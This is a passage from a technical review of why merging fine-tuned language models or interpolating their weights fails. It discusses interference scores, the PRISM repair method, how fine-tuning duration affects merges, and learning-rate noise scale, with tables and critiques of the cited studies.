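| Grammar (CoLA) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Pronoun reference (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

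In a statistical test, task had a strong effect (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on GLUE and 2 × 10⁻⁷ on the LoRA collection) and method had no significant effect (p = 0.58 and 0.99). Cao and colleagues conclude that merging fails mainly because some tasks are incompatible.

The task effect is convincing, but the method matters more than these p-values suggest. DARE lost an average of 63 percent of the specialists' accuracy on this model, compared with 17 percent for plain averaging. The researchers tested each factor separately, so the test for method treated the very large differences between tasks as noise. Testing both factors together would better detect differences between methods.

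Some of the failures also look like changes in how the model answers. The sentiment and grammar tasks have only two possible answers, so even guessing would score far above zero. The merged models probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. On duplicate questions, all five methods scored exactly 63.2 percent, which suggests the merged models gave the same answer every time. As with the instruction-following dip on the Qwen3-4B line, sampled outputs would show whether the models had lost the skill.

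### Hidden states predict collapse better than sign conflicts

Cao and colleagues then merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and tested whether five measures correlated with the loss. Four compare task vectors. The fifth compares hidden states, the vectors of internal activity that a network computes for an input. For each pair, they ran both specialists on five examples from every task and measured the distance between their hidden states in the last layer. The table shows p-values for each correlation.

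| Measure | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | SLERP | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between task vectors, relative to their size | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.085 | 0.834 |
| Share of weights with different signs | 0.460 | 0.659 | 0.379 | 0.408 | 0.882 |
| Difference at those weights, relative to total size | 0.170 | 0.235 | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| Cosine similarity of task vectors | 0.459 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.444 | 0.635 |
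| Hidden-state distance | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.145 |

Hidden-state distance is clearly the best of the five measures. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, compared with about 0.33 for the strongest weight measure. But with 28 pairs, a correlation has to be at least 0.37 in size to reach p = 0.05, so the test could easily miss a weak relationship.

The 28 pairs aren't independent either, because each specialist appears in seven of them. WNLI had by far the most unusual hidden states and also merged worst, so it may account for much of the correlation. In one LoRA group, replacing the least compatible task with a more compatible one reduced the worst loss from 71 percent to 18 or 19 percent. This supports using the measure to choose tasks, although removing the worst task from a group would usually help anyway.

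### What the bound proves

Cao and colleagues support this result with a theorem. Let Δ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two specialists (the root mean square over inputs), and let d be the number of dimensions in a hidden state. The distortion of a merge is the mean squared distance between its hidden states and those of the specialist it matches worst. The paper's introduction presents

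Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

as a minimum that no weighted average of the specialists can beat. The theorem itself proves something different: some weighted average has a distortion no greater than this. The proven minimum is Δ²/4.

The minimum follows from the triangle inequality. If two specialists are a distance Δ apart, any merged model must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. The upper limit comes from Jung's theorem, which gives the largest ball needed to enclose a set of points a given distance apart. At d = 4,096, the factor d/(2(d + 1)) is 0.4999 and barely changes with dimension, so the best merge has a distortion between a quarter and a half of Δ².

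The upper limit depends on two assumptions. The first is linear mode connectivity, which means that every weighted average of the specialists has the same low training loss. The second is that hidden states change linearly with the weights, so averaging the weights also averages the hidden states. The paper derives the second assumption from the first, but this doesn't follow, because different hidden states can give the same loss.

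The first assumption also rules out the failure that the theorem is supposed to explain, because if every weighted average has a low loss, none has collapsed on that loss. The theorem gives a reason to measure hidden-state distance, but we can't use it to predict how large that distance can get before a model's answers fail.

### A conflict score that includes size

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a weight-based measure that does predict many failures. (This is a different group from Lee, Jung and Baik, who studied sharpness-aware fine-tuning.) They define interference at each weight as the variance of the specialists' changes. For K specialists,

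I = (τ₁² + … + τ_K²)/K − (average change)²

For changes of +0.03 and −0.01, the average of the squares is 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the square of the average is 1 × 10⁻⁴, so the interference I is 4 × 10⁻⁴. If both changes were ten times smaller, the signs would still conflict, but the interference would be 100 times smaller.

Their score treats each specialist's change as a shared signal plus independent noise. Averaging K specialists reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √K. Multiplying the average by a coefficient c then multiplies what remains by c, which gives

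score = c·√(I/K)

where I is now an average over all the merged weights. The noise model is a simplification, since a large change in one specialist may be useful knowledge. Computing the score requires only the weights and takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a seven-billion-weight model.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They called a merge destructive if its average on six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity rose above 100. Seven merges were destructive. The score was above a threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³ for five of them and for none of the 15 harmless merges. The table shows a selection. The cancellation ratio is the share of interference that comes from changes in opposite directions.

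| Specialists merged | Score (× 10⁻³) | Cancellation ratio | Base | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Math + Coder | 4.25 | 0.293 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reasoning model + Coder | 4.24 | 0.291 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Math + Finance | 0.653 | 0.036 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder + Coder-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.013 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B math + chat | 0.228 | 0.348 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
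| Eight Qwen2.5-7B fine-tunes | 0.003 | 0.720 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Tulu-3 + its DPO version | 0.002 | 0.003 | 59.3 | 64.5 |

The researchers set the threshold using nine merges, then predicted the outcomes of 14 others before running them. Twelve predictions were correct, including one for a pair that they had deliberately pushed over the threshold by continued pretraining. They wrongly predicted that Math + Finance and Coder + Coder-Instruct would be harmless. Five of the 14 merges were destructive, and the researchers had used the score to predict three of them.

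The test is narrow. All the destructive merges use Qwen2.5 models, and four of the five with scores above the threshold include a Coder model. The default coefficient also makes the weight changes very small in large merges. Lee and colleagues average the task vectors of the K specialists, then multiply the average by another 1/K. Each task vector enters at 1/4 of its strength with two specialists and 1/64 with eight, so it is unsurprising that the eight-specialist model scores almost the same as the base.

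### Sign conflict points the wrong way

The direction measures did worse than chance. If we pick one destructive and one harmless merge at random, the cancellation ratio is higher for the destructive one only 25 percent of the time. A related measure of how poorly the specialists' changes agree is higher for the destructive one 8 percent of the time, and the interference score is higher 98 percent of the time.

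Sign disagreement alone does not explain failed merges. Task vectors from unrelated fine-tunes are close to orthogonal, so they disagree in sign on about half of all weights, but they are often small and merge safely. The Math and Coder task vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.26 and disagree on only 42 percent of weights, but they are much larger and their merge is destructive.

Two measures of the size of the weight changes separate destructive merges from harmless ones better than interference does. Lee and colleagues replaced the variance in their formula with either the average squared size of the specialists' changes or the squared size of the average change. Each measure separated all 22 merges perfectly, and the lowest destructive score was more than 20 times the highest harmless one. They made their advance predictions with the interference score, so the two size measures still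 need to be tested on predictions made in advance. But the results suggest that large movement away from the base matters more than disagreement between specialists.

### The math and code merge

The merge that Lee and colleagues studied most closely combines Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these two models scored 84.4 and 81.8 percent, and the base model scored 82.8. The merged model scored 22.0. Merging with TIES raised the score to 67.2, still far below all three original models.

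The researchers also varied c, which multiplies the average task vector and so sets the position on a straight line from the base model (c = 0) to the plain average of the two specialists (c = 1). They changed only the feed-forward layers (the parts of each block that process one token at a time) and left the other weights at their base values. GSM8K scores here differ slightly from those above because the prompt was different.

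| c | Six-benchmark average, plain | GSM8K, plain | Six-benchmark average, PRISM | GSM8K, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 83.8 | 68.1 | 83.8 |
| 0.3 | 63.4 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 83.0 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 23.0 | 67.8 | 82.4 |
| 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.2 | 67.9 | 81.8 |
| 1 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 65.8 |

The 22.0 percent result therefore comes from a half-strength average. At full strength, the merged model solves no problems at all.

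DARE is designed to reduce interference, but it made this merge worse, with a six-benchmark average of 30.0 at c = 0.5. Dropping 90 percent of the changes and multiplying the rest by ten keeps the expected change the same but makes the squared length of each task vector about ten times larger. For two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.26, this should make their average longer by a factor of √(20.52/2.52), or 2.85. Lee and colleagues measured the same factor, which means DARE moved the model nearly three times as far as merging without it.

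### What PRISM repairs

PRISM, their repair method, averages the specialists' changes first and removes weak values afterwards. It scales the task vectors to the same length, averages them, and calculates the interference in each layer. It then subtracts a threshold from the absolute size of every averaged change, setting the change to zero if it is smaller than the threshold. The threshold is

√(2·I·ln n)

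where n is the number of merged weights in the layer. With about 100 million weights, this is roughly six times √I. In a layer with the interference of the worked example, √I is 0.02 and the threshold is about 0.12, so the averaged change of 0.01 disappears.

So few changes pass this test that PRISM falls back on its minimum, which is to keep the largest 0.1 percent of changes in each weight matrix. In the Math and Coder merge, this brought the GSM8K score back to 81.4 percent and the six-benchmark average to 67.8, compared with the base model's average of 68.0. In all five merges above the threshold, the average ended within about half a point of the base model's.

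PRISM's merge is mostly a return to the base model, with an update only 2.2 percent as long as the plain average's. When Lee and colleagues shrank the plain average's update to the same length, the six-benchmark average was 68.1. PRISM did better on the HumanEval coding test, scoring 65.9 percent against 62.2 for the shrunken average and 62.8 for the base model, but its lead over the shrunken average was about six problems out of 164. PRISM prevented the collapse but did not keep the Math specialist's skill. On harder mathematics it scored 30.2 percent, compared with 38.2 for the base model and 53.6 for the specialist.

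PRISM did not repair the two destructive merges that the score missed. It skips the threshold when the cancellation ratio is below 0.1, on the assumption that changes made by only one specialist may be useful. Both merges had ratios below 0.1, so PRISM returned the same damaged models as plain averaging, with scores of 37.0 and 39.3.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Cao and colleagues found no weight measure that predicted collapse, whereas Lee and colleagues found several. The main difference is that all four measures in the first study ignore absolute size. Three are ratios and one is a cosine, so doubling both task vectors leaves them unchanged but doubles the interference score used in the second study. In both studies, measures of direction alone were poor predictors.

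Hidden-state distance and interference are also more alike than they look. For two specialists, the variance at each weight is

I = (τ₁ − τ₂)²/4

which is a quarter of the squared distance between them. The proven minimum in the first study, Δ²/4, is a quarter of the squared distance between their hidden states. One measures distance in the weights, and the other measures how far that distance changes the network's internal activity. Hidden states should be more informative when a small change to an important weight matters more than a large change elsewhere. Interference has the advantage that it needs no test inputs.

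The studies also define failure differently. Cao and colleagues compare the merged model with each specialist, while Lee and colleagues compare it with the base. A merge that dilutes every new skill is therefore bad by the first measure but harmless by the second. A direct comparison would report both measures for the same merges.

### What carries over to a single line

Interpolating between base and aligned weights involves only one task vector, so the sign step in TIES has no effect and the method reduces to trimming and scaling. For example, *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses TIES with one task vector, merging a language model back into a vision-language model to recover reasoning skills lost in visual training.

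The interference score also stops working when K = 1, because the average change is then the change itself and the variance is τ² − τ² = 0 at every weight. The score and PRISM's threshold are both zero no matter how far the aligned model is from the base, so a low score can't show that interpolating between the two models is safe.

If the base counts as a second specialist with a task vector of zero, the variance at each weight is τ²/4, which only measures the size of the update. Size alone can't explain why interpolation between the base and aligned models fails, because the aligned model is the point on that line furthest from the base, and it works. In a merge of specialists, nobody has trained the model at the far end of the line, so it isn't guaranteed to work.

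Two of the merges come close to a single line and have opposite outcomes. Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct started from Qwen2.5-Coder, so both contain the same large change from code training. Averaging their task vectors and halving the result gives approximately

θ_base + ½τ_code + ¼τ_alignment

The alignment change is comparatively small, so the merged model is near the midpoint between the general Qwen2.5 base and the Coder. The specialists' weight changes barely conflict, yet the six-benchmark average falls from 68.1 to 39.3. The Tulu-3 merge is similar, but both of its models are aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with no large code-training step. It scores 64.5, five points above the base.

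This is stronger evidence of a real barrier between the Qwen2.5 base and the Coder than Wang's block-by-block test, because the starting point here is the intact base with its normal scores. It still isn't proof, because Lee and colleagues moved only the feed-forward layers, and the damage could come from a mismatch between those half-changed layers and the unchanged attention layers.

Sign conflict matters again when a developer averages several aligned checkpoints, such as runs with different data or reward models. Yadav and colleagues found conflicts even between models fine-tuned on the same task. The developer can calculate the interference score for these checkpoints as usual. Conflicts appear to be smaller after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

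A single τ can also hide conflicts between training stages. Suppose SFT changes a weight by +0.03 and later preference training changes it by −0.01, for a total of +0.02. Ordinary interpolation scales both changes together, so at α = 0.5 the weight changes by +0.01. If the developer instead keeps all of the SFT change and half of the preference change, the weight changes by +0.025.

The second option is more like merging because it changes the balance between the stages. But the stages were trained in sequence, not as independent specialists. Preference training made its −0.01 change to a model that already had the +0.03 change. The later change may have been a correction to the earlier one, and a vote on signs could discard it.

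## Does longer fine-tuning on more data break interpolation?

Longer fine-tuning often makes specialist models harder to merge, but there is much less evidence that it breaks interpolation between a base model and a model trained from it. A developer can lengthen fine-tuning by making more passes over the same dataset, until the model has little left to learn except the examples it still gets wrong, or by supplying fresh text, as in continued pretraining. Most published experiments use the first method.

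### Better specialists, worse merges

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned CLIP on eight image-classification tasks and T5-Base on seven language tasks, doubling the number of training steps from 2 up to 2,048. They merged the specialists trained for the same number of steps. They retuned the merging coefficients on validation data for every duration and random seed, so that models trained for longer were not merged using a coefficient suited to short training.

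Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 88.4 to 90.0 percent on the image tasks and from 78.2 to 81.9 percent on the language tasks. Most merges got worse over the same period. Each cell in the table gives the merged model's best accuracy at any duration, followed by its accuracy at 2,048 steps.

| Merging method | CLIP, full fine-tuning | CLIP, LoRA | T5, full fine-tuning |
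|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.9 → 65.9 | 65.4 → 60.3 | 65.2 → 65.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 72.7 → 69.8 | 67.0 → 61.1 | 73.7 → 70.1 |
| TIES | 75.8 → 73.8 | 66.9 → 50.7 | 75.7 → 72.2 |
| DARE | 72.6 → 69.6 | 64.7 → 58.8 | fell by 4.6 |

With full fine-tuning, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all peaked at 256 steps. Methods that rebuild the merged update from its main directions peaked at 256 or 512 steps on the image tasks and then lost only 0.6 to 1.2 points. Plain averaging stayed steady but was less accurate than the other methods.

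LoRA merges peaked earlier and fell further. Horoi and colleagues used rank 8, so each update could change its weight matrix in only eight independent directions. On CLIP, the merges peaked at 64 or 128 fine-tuning steps, and even plain averaging then lost five points. On T5, TIES lost 9.9 points and plain averaging lost between two and three. Ranks from 16 to 256 reduced the losses on CLIP.

Larger models showed the same pattern. With a larger CLIP model, TIES peaked at 87.7 percent after 512 steps, then fell to 86.2 percent. BERT's TIES merge peaked earlier, at 69.0 percent after only 32 steps, and fell further, ending at 58.5 percent.

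### Do memorised examples cause the damage?

Horoi and colleagues blame memorisation. They ranked the training images by how far a barely trained model's predictions were from the correct labels. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the total loss, so later training mostly consisted of fitting them.

To measure memorisation directly, they trained 40 models on each image dataset, leaving a different random selection of examples out of each run. For each example, they compared the confidence of models that had trained on it with that of models that had not. The difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 for hard examples, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. Merging undid much of this late learning. More than half of the training examples that the specialists got right but the merged models got wrong were among the hardest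 30 percent.

This doesn't prove that memorisation caused the damage. A model is usually least certain about hard examples, so almost any disturbance would affect them first. Removing the hardest 1 to 10 percent of examples from training also made the merges worse, so training on them helped somewhat.

Interference is the proposed link between memorisation and failed merges, but two of the measurements mainly show that the specialists moved further. Sign conflicts barely increased, from 7.77 percent of compared weights at 256 steps to 8.03 percent at 2,048. A measure labelled "variance" grew 6.4-fold, but its formula assumes the average change at each weight is zero. It therefore measures the average squared size of the changes, whether or not the specialists disagree.

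This fits the evidence from failed merges that the size of an update matters more than its direction. But size can't explain the whole decline, because Horoi and colleagues tuned the merging coefficient at every fine-tuning duration, and a smaller coefficient can shrink an update that has grown too large. Something else about the late updates must have made them harder to combine, and memorisation is a plausible cause.

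### Stopping specialists early

The practical remedy is to stop training each specialist when its validation accuracy levels off. For T5, Horoi and colleagues checked accuracy every 100 steps and stopped after five checks without improvement, so training lasted 485 steps on average. These specialists were as accurate as those trained for 2,048 steps (82.3 percent compared with 82.0), but merging them with task arithmetic gave 75.0 percent instead of 70.1, and merging them with TIES gave 76.9 instead of 72.2.

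Both scores also beat the best merge of specialists trained for the same number of steps, probably because some tasks need much more training than others. Only plain averaging's score fell, from 65.0 to 63.4.

On CLIP, a similar rule raised the TIES merge of LoRA specialists from 50.7 to 67.1 percent. With full fine-tuning, the gain was under one point for TIES and nearly three points for task arithmetic. A developer who expects others to merge a model could therefore release both the final checkpoint and one from around when validation accuracy levels off.

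### A study in which TIES improves

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the best fine-tuning duration depends on the merging method. They trained Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights to specialize in mathematics, code, instruction-following, multilingual questions or safety, using 10,000 examples per domain. They used LoRA at rank 16 on a base compressed to four bits per weight. They trained each specialist for five times as many steps as it took to reach its lowest validation loss, and merged the specialists at eight points along the way.

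Plain averaging worked best with short training and had lost 14 to 23 points by the end. TIES usually worked best when training continued past the validation optimum. On mathematics with the largest model, plain averaging fell from 64.8 percent at a quarter of the optimal duration to 20.3 percent at five times that duration, while TIES rose from 60.3 percent to a peak of 66.7 percent at three times the optimal duration.

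The next table gives average scores on the four domains other than safety. The first number in each cell is for specialists at their validation optimum, and the second is the best result at any duration.

| Merging method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 20.6 → 23.6 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 48.1 → 54.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 28.7 → 30.9 | 39.6 → 43.7 | 58.2 → 62.3 |
| TIES | 28.6 → 31.1 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 51.1 → 59.8 |
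| DARE with TIES | 28.1 → 29.1 | 34.7 → 37.0 | 51.5 → 55.1 |

The second numbers are somewhat inflated. They combine the best duration for each domain, so a single merged model may not reach them, and the best of eight scores can't be lower than the score at the optimum. They also don't support the paper's advice that long training with TIES or DARE gives the best merged models at every size, because task arithmetic did better for the two larger models, mostly with shorter training.

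Safety results were less consistent. With the 4B model, TIES merges refused 53.5 percent of harmful requests when fine-tuning stopped at the validation optimum and 68.5 percent when it ran three times as long. With the 2B model, the refusal rate fell from 36.0 to 16.5 percent over the same range. When the 4B specialists were merged by plain averaging, the rate fell from 25.5 percent at the optimum to 6.0 percent at five times that length.

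Kozodoi and colleagues also interpolated between pairs of specialists. The average loss barrier grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the optimum. They conclude that low-rank updates keep the specialists in one basin. Their formula subtracts the plain average of the endpoint losses, so some of the growth may only reflect a widening gap between the two specialists' losses on the same text. The barrier also can't explain what happens when five specialists are merged, because their average doesn't lie on the line between any two of them.

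### Why the two studies disagree

Results differ across studies for both plain averaging and TIES. In Horoi and colleagues' experiments, plain averaging was stable with full fine-tuning and lost a few points with LoRA, while TIES got worse in every setting. In the Qwen experiments, plain averaging lost far more, but TIES improved.

Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their higher LoRA rank, 16 instead of 8, helped TIES. Rank alone is unlikely to explain the result. In the CLIP tests, higher ranks reduced the loss from long training but didn't turn it into a gain. A higher rank should also have helped plain averaging, but plain averaging did worse with Qwen.

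The CLIP runs also used a different learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rose briefly and then decayed. T5 and Qwen both trained at a constant rate after any warm-up, yet TIES still got worse on T5. The size of the learning rate could matter too. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that large and small learning rates produce qualitatively different language models even when both reach the same fine-tuning loss. Models with the same loss may therefore not merge equally well.

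Merge scaling is a more promising explanation. Horoi and colleagues tuned the TIES coefficient at every training duration, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues describe a coefficient search only for task arithmetic. If a fixed coefficient gives each specialist's task vector too little weight, longer training can help simply by making the task vectors larger.

The same effect could explain why plain averaging stayed level in the CLIP experiment. Averaging eight specialists dilutes each task vector to an eighth of its strength. With full fine-tuning, plain averaging's best result was about seven points below task arithmetic's, which suggests the merged update was too small. Longer training would have offset some of the dilution while also adding damage. With LoRA, that gap was under two points, so there was less dilution to offset, and plain averaging declined.

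The way the Qwen adapters were combined may matter as well. LoRA stores each update as a product of two small matrices, B and A. Averaging two finished updates gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the matrices first and multiplying them afterwards gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

The two middle terms combine halves of different specialists that were not trained to work together. With five specialists, there would be 20 such terms and only five trained ones. Horoi and colleagues warn against merging this way. Kozodoi and colleagues describe their result as a single adapter but don't specify how they combined the matrices. If they merged this way, the mismatched terms would help explain why the plain average of the 0.8B specialists scored 5.5 points below the original base, even at the validation optimum.

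Finally, the two studies define overtraining differently. Kozodoi and colleagues count it from the point of lowest validation loss, whereas Horoi and colleagues' stopping rules use accuracy. Loss can start rising while accuracy is still improving, because a model that becomes more confident incurs a higher loss on its remaining mistakes. Some of the "overfitted" Qwen specialists may therefore still have been learning useful skills. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a newly tuned TIES coefficient at each duration, and with finished updates instead of separate matrices, would test the two most likely explanations.

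### Continued pretraining on fresh text

Lee and colleagues varied the amount of fresh data. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical titles and abstracts from PubMed. Each training step used 262,144 tokens. As training continued, they calculated the pair's interference score, the weight-based measure they had used to predict failed merges.

| Stage | Tokens per specialist | Learning rate | Score (× 10⁻³) | Base | Merged |
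|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 billion | 10⁻⁴ | 0.699 | 56.1 | 55.4 |
| Second | a further 1.05 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 |

During the first stage, the score grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, and merging at the end of the stage was harmless. The fitted curve would cross the danger threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³ at about 7.5 billion tokens. It would reach 4.17 × 10⁻³, the lowest score among the destructive merges above the threshold, at about 36 billion tokens.

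Lee and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold instead of training that far at the lower rate, and the score passed both levels within about another billion tokens. They had predicted that merging would now be destructive, and the merged model scored 20.3 points below the base. Both specialists had meanwhile improved in their own domains, with perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2 on Japanese text and from 7.2 to 7.0 on PubMed.

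This is good evidence that a specialist can improve while becoming harder to merge, but it doesn't show that two billion tokens are too many. The second stage changed the learning rate as well as the amount of data. The 20.3-point loss is also measured against the base, not the specialists. Intensive training on Japanese could lower English benchmark scores by itself, so part of the loss may come from forgetting rather than merging.

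### Why distance can grow as a square root

Suppose each training step moves the weights by a distance s, and the steps point in independent random directions. The squared distance after D steps is the sum of the squared step lengths plus the dot products between different steps:

‖τ‖² = Σ ‖sₜ‖² + 2 Σ sₜ·sᵤ

The dot products average out to zero, which leaves a squared distance of Ds². The distance is therefore s√D, so four times as many steps take the model only twice as far. If every step points in the same direction, nothing cancels and the distance is sD, which grows linearly with the number of steps.

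Real training mixes the two. The next table assumes a random movement of 1 per step and a steady drift of 0.01 per step.

| Steps | Distance from random movement | Distance from steady drift | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 141 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,050 |

A square-root curve over a short run can therefore hide a small, steady drift that dominates later. The model may still be learning during the short run, because that drift can contain the useful change.

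*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) tests the random-walk law in two language models trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and favours those that earn more reward. In both models, squared distance grew in proportion to the number of steps and stayed within 4 percent of the predicted value.

Gradient training is less random than a random walk, but the random-walk estimate of distance is often of the right order. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, so a random walk would move a typical weight by about η√D over D steps. For the first stage of Lee and colleagues' experiment, which had 3,815 steps, that is 0.0062, while steady drift would give 0.38. If the two task vectors were equally long and nearly orthogonal, the final score implies a movement of about 0.0028, which is 45 percent of the random-walk distance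 and less than 1 percent of the steady-drift distance.

*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) gives similar figures for one layer of a model during pretraining. Over 1,000 steps, the weights moved 51 to 67 percent as far as a random walk would take them. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they moved 65 percent as far early in training but 30 percent as far late in training, because successive steps increasingly cancelled each other. If continued pretraining behaved the same way, the merge would cross the threshold later than the square-root curve predicts. The estimate of 7.5 billion tokens is a rough guess because the merge could also cross earlier, if the weights drifted steadily in one direction.

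When training repeats data, the change in weights can also grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. In Horoi and colleagues' CLIP runs, going from 16 to 2,048 steps multiplied the average squared change in the most-changed weights by 77, so the root-mean-square change grew by a factor of 8.8. With 128 times as many steps, a random walk would increase it by a factor of 11.3, and steady drift by a factor of 128.

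The random-walk formula also accounts for much of the jump in the second stage of continued pretraining. Steps five times as long add 25 times as much squared distance, so 4,000 of them add as much as 100,000 steps at the lower learning rate. The formula predicts a score of about 3.6 × 10⁻³, which is above the threshold. The measured score of 5.19 × 10⁻³ is higher still, so the steps may have cancelled each other out less than before.

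If the curvature per unit of distance stays the same, doubling the training doubles the curvature c along the interpolation line when the weights follow a random walk, but quadruples it when they drift steadily.

### What happens on a single line?

Interpolating back towards the base can help a model that has trained for too long. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B on a fixed set of mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs at a constant learning rate. The longer run lowered the training loss from 0.111 to 0.002 and made the model far more certain of each token, but accuracy on competition mathematics rose only from 15.2 to 15.8 percent. The 32-epoch model then gained less from reinforcement learning.

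They tried to repair it by interpolating between the base model (α = 0) and the 32-epoch model (α = 1) before starting reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores afterwards.

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-epoch model | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32-epoch model | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| α = 0.6 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
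| α = 0.5 | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| α = 0.4 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Fusing the excessively fine-tuned model with the base at α = 0.5 recovered all of the overall score it had lost. Liu and colleagues then reset a small number of overconfident neurons to their base values, which raised the score to 17.5. Using both steps also raised the 2-epoch model's score from 17.0 to 17.6, so the benefit isn't specific to excessive fine-tuning.

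These results show that the interpolated model can still learn, but not that it performs well immediately after interpolation. Before reinforcement learning, the fused and reset model scored only 5.4 overall, compared with 10.0 for the 32-epoch model. Without the base model's score on the same tests, it is unclear whether 5.4 falls below both endpoints or between them, as in an ordinary trade-off.

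*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* tests this more directly by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B for up to ten epochs on 30,000 mathematics problems and averaging the weights of each later checkpoint with those from the end of the first epoch. As training continued, the later checkpoints became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. The averaged model kept improving on both measures. If longer training were breaking interpolation, the averaged model should have gotten worse. However, interpolating from a model already fine-tuned for one epoch is easier than interpolating from the base model.

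*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a pretrained vision-language model to recognise bird species for 40 epochs. Halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights (α = 0.5), the main score on the training task was 91.5, compared with 91.1 for the fine-tuned model, and the score on a separate set of birds rose from 71.6 to 82.3. The test shows no sign of interpolation breaking down, but it used one training run and only a few values of α.

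All three experiments repeat a fixed dataset. For large amounts of fresh data, the best evidence of a break on a single line is still the failed merge of Qwen2.5-Coder with its instruct version, which is inconclusive. A cleaner test would be to interpolate all the weights between the base and each saved Japanese and biomedical checkpoint, which would show whether a barrier appears as the token count grows. Comparing the two learning rates would help separate the effect of more data from that of larger steps.

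## Do large learning rates break interpolation?

A large learning rate has two opposing effects on interpolation. It makes each training step longer, so the aligned model usually ends up further from the base, which makes a barrier between them more likely. But it also keeps training out of sharply curved regions, and a longer update is less likely to meet a barrier in flatter ones. In early tests on small networks, Lucas and colleagues saw more failures at high rates, while Vlaar and Frankle got their worst interpolation results at a middle rate.

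The second effect comes from how gradient descent behaves in a valley. Suppose the loss is ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the bottom. One step at learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − ηh). If h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. Training at η = 0.01 can therefore settle in valleys with a curvature of up to 200, but at η = 0.1 the limit is 20. This limit is exact only for plain gradient descent on a parabola, and it restricts only positive curvature. Barriers require negative curvature, so a large learning rate doesn't guarantee that there is no barrier between the two models.

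### The effective noise scale

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combine three training settings into one number, the effective noise scale:

S = η / (B(1 − μ))

B is the batch size, the number of examples used for each step. Smaller batches give noisier steps. μ is the momentum, the fraction of each step that carries over into the next. The full formula also includes the variance of the gradients, so S can only be compared between runs on the same data.

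| Learning rate | Batch size | Momentum | Noise scale S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.9 | 0.01 / 12.8 = 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 0.9 | 0.2 / 12.8 = 0.0156 |
| 0.025 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.025 / 1.6 = 0.0156 |

The last two runs have the same noise scale, although their learning rates differ by a factor of eight.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they trained two copies while lowering the learning rate, then averaged the copies' weights. They measured the merging gain, the accuracy of the averaged model minus that of the single models. As the learning rate increased, the gain fell with a batch size of 16 but rose with a batch size of 128 or 256. When they plotted the gain against S instead, the curves for the different batch sizes lined up, and the gain rose, peaked and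 then fell as S increased.

The first two rows of the table are settings from their CIFAR-100 runs. The median gain from merging was 0.2 percent at a learning rate of 0.01 and 1.2 percent at 0.2, although the single models were about 75 percent accurate at both rates. Smaller batches and higher momentum also increased the gain, which was about 1 percent with a batch size of 16 and almost zero with 256. Past the peak, very large learning rates made merging fail, and very strong weight decay also damaged the single models.

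### A larger gain is not a safer line

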